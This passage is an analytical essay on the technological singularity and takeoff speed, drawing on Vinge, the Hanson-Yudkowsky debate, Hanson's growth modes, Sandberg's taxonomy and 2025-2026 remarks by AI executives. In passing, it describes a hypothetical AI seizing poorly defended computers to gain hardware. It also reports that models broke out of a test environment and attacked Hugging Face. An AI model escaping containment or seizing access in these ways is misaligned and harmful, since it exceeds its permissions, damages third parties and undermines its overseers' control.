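Vinge thought a hard takeoff was plausible. In his 1993 essay he expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and said its trigger might surprise even the researchers responsible. In 1998 he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome. By 2008 he was more cautious. He told Orban that most of his friends considered a takeoff of about a hundred hours terribly unlikely, and claimed only that it was less implausible than some people thought.

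Vinge's main reason was the rise of humans among the animals. Natural selection can adapt one species to hunt another, but very slowly. Palaeolithic people worked out how to do it, and they must have seemed impossibly quick to the animals around them. Vinge speculated that something smarter than people would bring an equivalent speed-up. A thousandfold speed-up, the low end of the range in his 1993 essay, would compress a decade of human progress into 88 hours, which is within his limit for a hard takeoff. He did not do this calculation himself.

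He found a little more support in the Slammer worm, malicious software that, as he remembered it, reached nearly every vulnerable computer in the world within about 20 minutes. He thought a superhuman mind running on a network might bootstrap itself in an afternoon. But because a worm only copies a finished program, Slammer is evidence that an AI could spread quickly, not that it could quickly become more intelligent.

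The distinction between soft and hard takeoffs mattered to Vinge because it determines whether anyone can prepare. He thought a soft takeoff left room for planning and experiment, and saw many reasons to be hopeful about it. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake. The hard takeoff he feared most was an arms race in which two states compress the equivalent of decades of espionage into the race's last few hours.

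### The 2008 debate over a sudden local rise

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about the speed of the change in blog posts in late 2008, now collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both expected very fast growth eventually, but they disagreed about whether a single AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind.

In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that people whose brains stay much the same have improved technology at a roughly exponential rate. He thought it would be very odd if the curve kept that shape once computers that were themselves improving did the research. He expected progress either to die out or to shoot up, because a gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. He did not claim that growth would literally reach infinity in a finite time.

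He also described three sources of sudden progress that don't depend on this feedback:

- An AI might suddenly get far more hardware. Suppose it runs on a thousand processors and would need fifty years to make the improvements it has already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rents more. If 10,000 times as much computing power makes it only ten times faster at improving itself, the fifty years still shrink to five.
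- Hardware might already be far ahead of the theory of how to think with it. Processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Whoever found the right software would get a large jump in ability at once.
- An AI might come to understand AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook. Yudkowsky expected the real takeoff at that point.

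A commenter, Phil, objected that someone who admits he can't calculate the trajectory can't rule out a takeoff of six months. Yudkowsky answered that one can estimate how small a target is without knowing exactly where an asteroid will go. He argued that people can follow only a narrow range of all possible speeds, so an AI would probably be either much slower or much faster. Phil replied that people would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and that even afterward it would depend on the human economy for its parts.

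Phil's reply weakens the keyhole argument considerably. The keyhole is small only if the AI's speed is unrelated to the speed of the people around it. The partial feedback that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for present-day AI research is one path through it, because it speeds up progress without an explosion. The argument from surplus hardware doesn't depend on the keyhole, but it works only if the missing software arrives all at once.

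Tools sometimes help to improve each other in a burst, but Hanson counted at most three such "storms" in human history that substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. Douglas Engelbart's team came closest to trying to cause such a burst deliberately. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for the people who build tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team displaced almost nothing. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

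Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had failed where human brains had succeeded because competitors differ in how quickly they can use their output to improve themselves. Engelbart's team had better tools each year, but its members were no more intelligent than before, so the case is weak evidence against Yudkowsky.

In real forecasts, too, growth can be sudden or become infinite without doing both. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes a "slow takeoff" predicted by Paul Christiano that is continuous but leads to hyperbolic growth. Taken literally, Christiano's curve has a finite-time singularity with no jump before it, while Yudkowsky's has jumps but stays finite.

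### Growth modes

Hanson also expected a sudden break, but in the growth rate of the whole economy. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, June 2008), he described a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends" and argued that at least two had already occurred.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hunting | about 250,000 years | | 9 |
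| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold | 10 so far |

On this view, growth is roughly exponential within each mode, and each change of mode takes much less time than the old economy took to double. Farming took over within a few millennia and industry within a few centuries. If the next change follows the pattern, dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own range, a week to a month, is somewhat shorter than these factors give. He warned that it would be foolish either to count on all the patterns continuing or to ignore them.

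He explained how steady progress in machines could cause such a jump. He pictured the tasks in an economy as a landscape, with the most human tasks on the highest ground, and machines' abilities as a rising sea. For a long time the water covers a little more land each year. If many human jobs lie on a wide plateau, a small rise floods all of it once the water reaches that height. The economy can then manufacture workers instead of raising and educating them.

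An instant change in the growth rate is probably the best case for calling finite growth a singularity. It puts a corner in the curve, so the word fits in a strict sense even though nothing diverges. The past examples also show that such a change is possible.

Whether a growth curve appears to have a sudden break depends on the time scale. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) fits a sum of exponentials, among other formulas, to world output, and such a sum is smooth everywhere. Suppose output consists of a farming part that doubles every 900 years and an industrial part that doubles every 15. The industrial share then takes about 97 years to rise from 10% to 90%. On a chart of seven thousand years this looks like a corner, but people living through it would see a gradual change over several generations. If the next mode doubled every month, the same shift would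 take about six months, which would feel sudden to nearly everyone.

This defence doesn't work for Kurzweil, who expects the same smooth trend to continue through 2045, with no change of mode, and denies that the Singularity is a discrete event. Hanson's usage also drops two things that people often associate with the word, uniqueness and unpredictability. He describes more than one singularity, and he thought he could predict what follows one well enough to forecast wages, interest rates and even the size of robots' bodies.

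Hanson had earlier used the word for something more gradual. In June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) defined it as "a period of extremely rapid growth". Hanson thought a single technology was unlikely to cause such growth quickly, because a technology that transforms one part of the economy soon meets bottlenecks in the others. He thought all new technologies together might move the world into fast growth over roughly a century and a half.

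Yudkowsky disputed the comparison with farming and industry. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he complained of "reference class tennis". One critic had classed the Singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which the critic alleged had never come true, while Hanson classed it with past jumps in growth and made a very different prediction. Yudkowsky's complaint is fair, because both comparisons use real history and neither critic has shown that his is the right one. The complaint also applies to Vinge's comparison with the rise of humans.

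### Nine meanings and one confusion

Sandberg's review of models of the singularity begins by listing nine meanings he found in the literature: accelerating change, self-improving technology, an intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, a prediction horizon, a phase transition, a complexity disaster, an inflexion point and infinite progress. A complexity disaster is a crisis that comes when a society's growing interconnections make it unstable. He found three main groups among the nine meanings, close to Yudkowsky's three schools.

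Only infinite progress requires a divergence, and Sandberg thought that few people, if any, found infinite progress plausible. His one possible exception was the physicist Frank Tipler, who proposed that a collapsing universe would reach a state of infinite information at its final singularity. Even in Tipler's scenario, the inhabitants would never experience the end, because the finite time remaining would contain infinite subjective time.

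As meanings of "singularity", a phase transition and a complexity disaster imply a change of regime, while accelerating change and an inflexion point require no break. Sandberg noted that each meaning can also be local or global, and fast or slow. Writers often combine several meanings, and he cited Vinge's 1993 essay as an example.

According to Sandberg, the word leads people to assume that a technological singularity must involve a mathematical one, so they conclude that it is physically impossible and ignore the whole subject. This is a mistake, because an argument against infinite progress applies to only one of the word's nine meanings.

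One of his models shows how a sudden break can appear without acceleration. It formalises a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate while human intelligence stays the same. Suppose machines start at 0 and gain one point a year, and all humans score between 95 and 100. For 95 years the machines seem hopelessly stupid to people, who notice differences near their own level much more than differences far below it. In the next five years, the machines pass everyone from the least able person to the greatest genius. People would experience this as a leap, although the machines would have kept improving at the same rate.

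### The word in 2025 and 2026

AISafety.info reports that researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, no longer use the word "singularity" much. The heads of AI companies have started using it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that the change was so far much less strange than it seemed it should be. In Vinge's terms, this claim requires a soft takeoff, one so gradual that people can dispute whether it has begun. The event horizon metaphor suits a change that still seems so ordinary, but it does not suit Altman's confidence about what comes next, for which the essay gives a timeline.

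Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, understood the horizon differently, as the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is closer to Good's explosion. Altman claimed less than that. As Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained*, Altman's essay describes only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from an AI that updates its own code autonomously. Shivam regards self-improvement as a threshold that can be checked, since a system either improves itself or doesn't. But a larval version implies degrees, so there may be no single moment at which self-improvement begins.

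"Gentle" can also mean harmless, which is a separate claim from being gradual. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Altman's reassurance, arguing that the default outcome is clearly not good. A slow change can still end badly, though it gives people more time to act.

In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" and "this is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Chinese report on the same interview, 新智元's *奥特曼马斯克豪言：我们已进入奇点！* (2026), reports him saying that everything is growing exponentially and that no single moment looks like the tipping point, although he also called the present a decisive period.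 These remarks are hard to reconcile. If growth is exponential and no moment stands out, "the moment" can only be a period he considers important for other reasons, much as Kurzweil treats the 2040s.

Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual version with Kurzweil's, which he describes as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. Kurzweil rejects both parts of that description, which resembles the strong claim Vinge made in 1995. Altman and Kurzweil hold similar views on whether there is a sudden break. Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) similarly defines the word as the point when progress outruns people's ability to predict or control it. Altman can't fully mean that either, since he predicted in the same interview that the result would be "hugely positive".

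Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used the word in another sense after a Google event in May 2026, when he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity" and called current progress with AI agents a dress rehearsal. In his remark, the singularity has to be an event that still lies ahead, such as the emergence of superintelligence, but "foothills" suggests a gradual climb towards it. Shivam also includes Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived. That claim is about a level of ability and doesn't depend on any sense of "singularity".

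Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" three days before Altman's remark, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. He didn't define the term. A rapid series of striking results is enough to support the claim of accelerating change, which doesn't require a sudden break, but it isn't enough to support the claim of an intelligence explosion.

Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the attack on Hugging Face didn't show that the singularity had arrived. For that, he would need to see people lose control of an AI that set its own goals and could sustain itself. The models had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson's test is about who is in control. None of Sandberg's nine meanings covers this, but Vinge's 2003 note comes close when it describes the takeoff as a transition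 to "superhuman control". An AI could pass Jackson's test at any growth rate, including a slow one.
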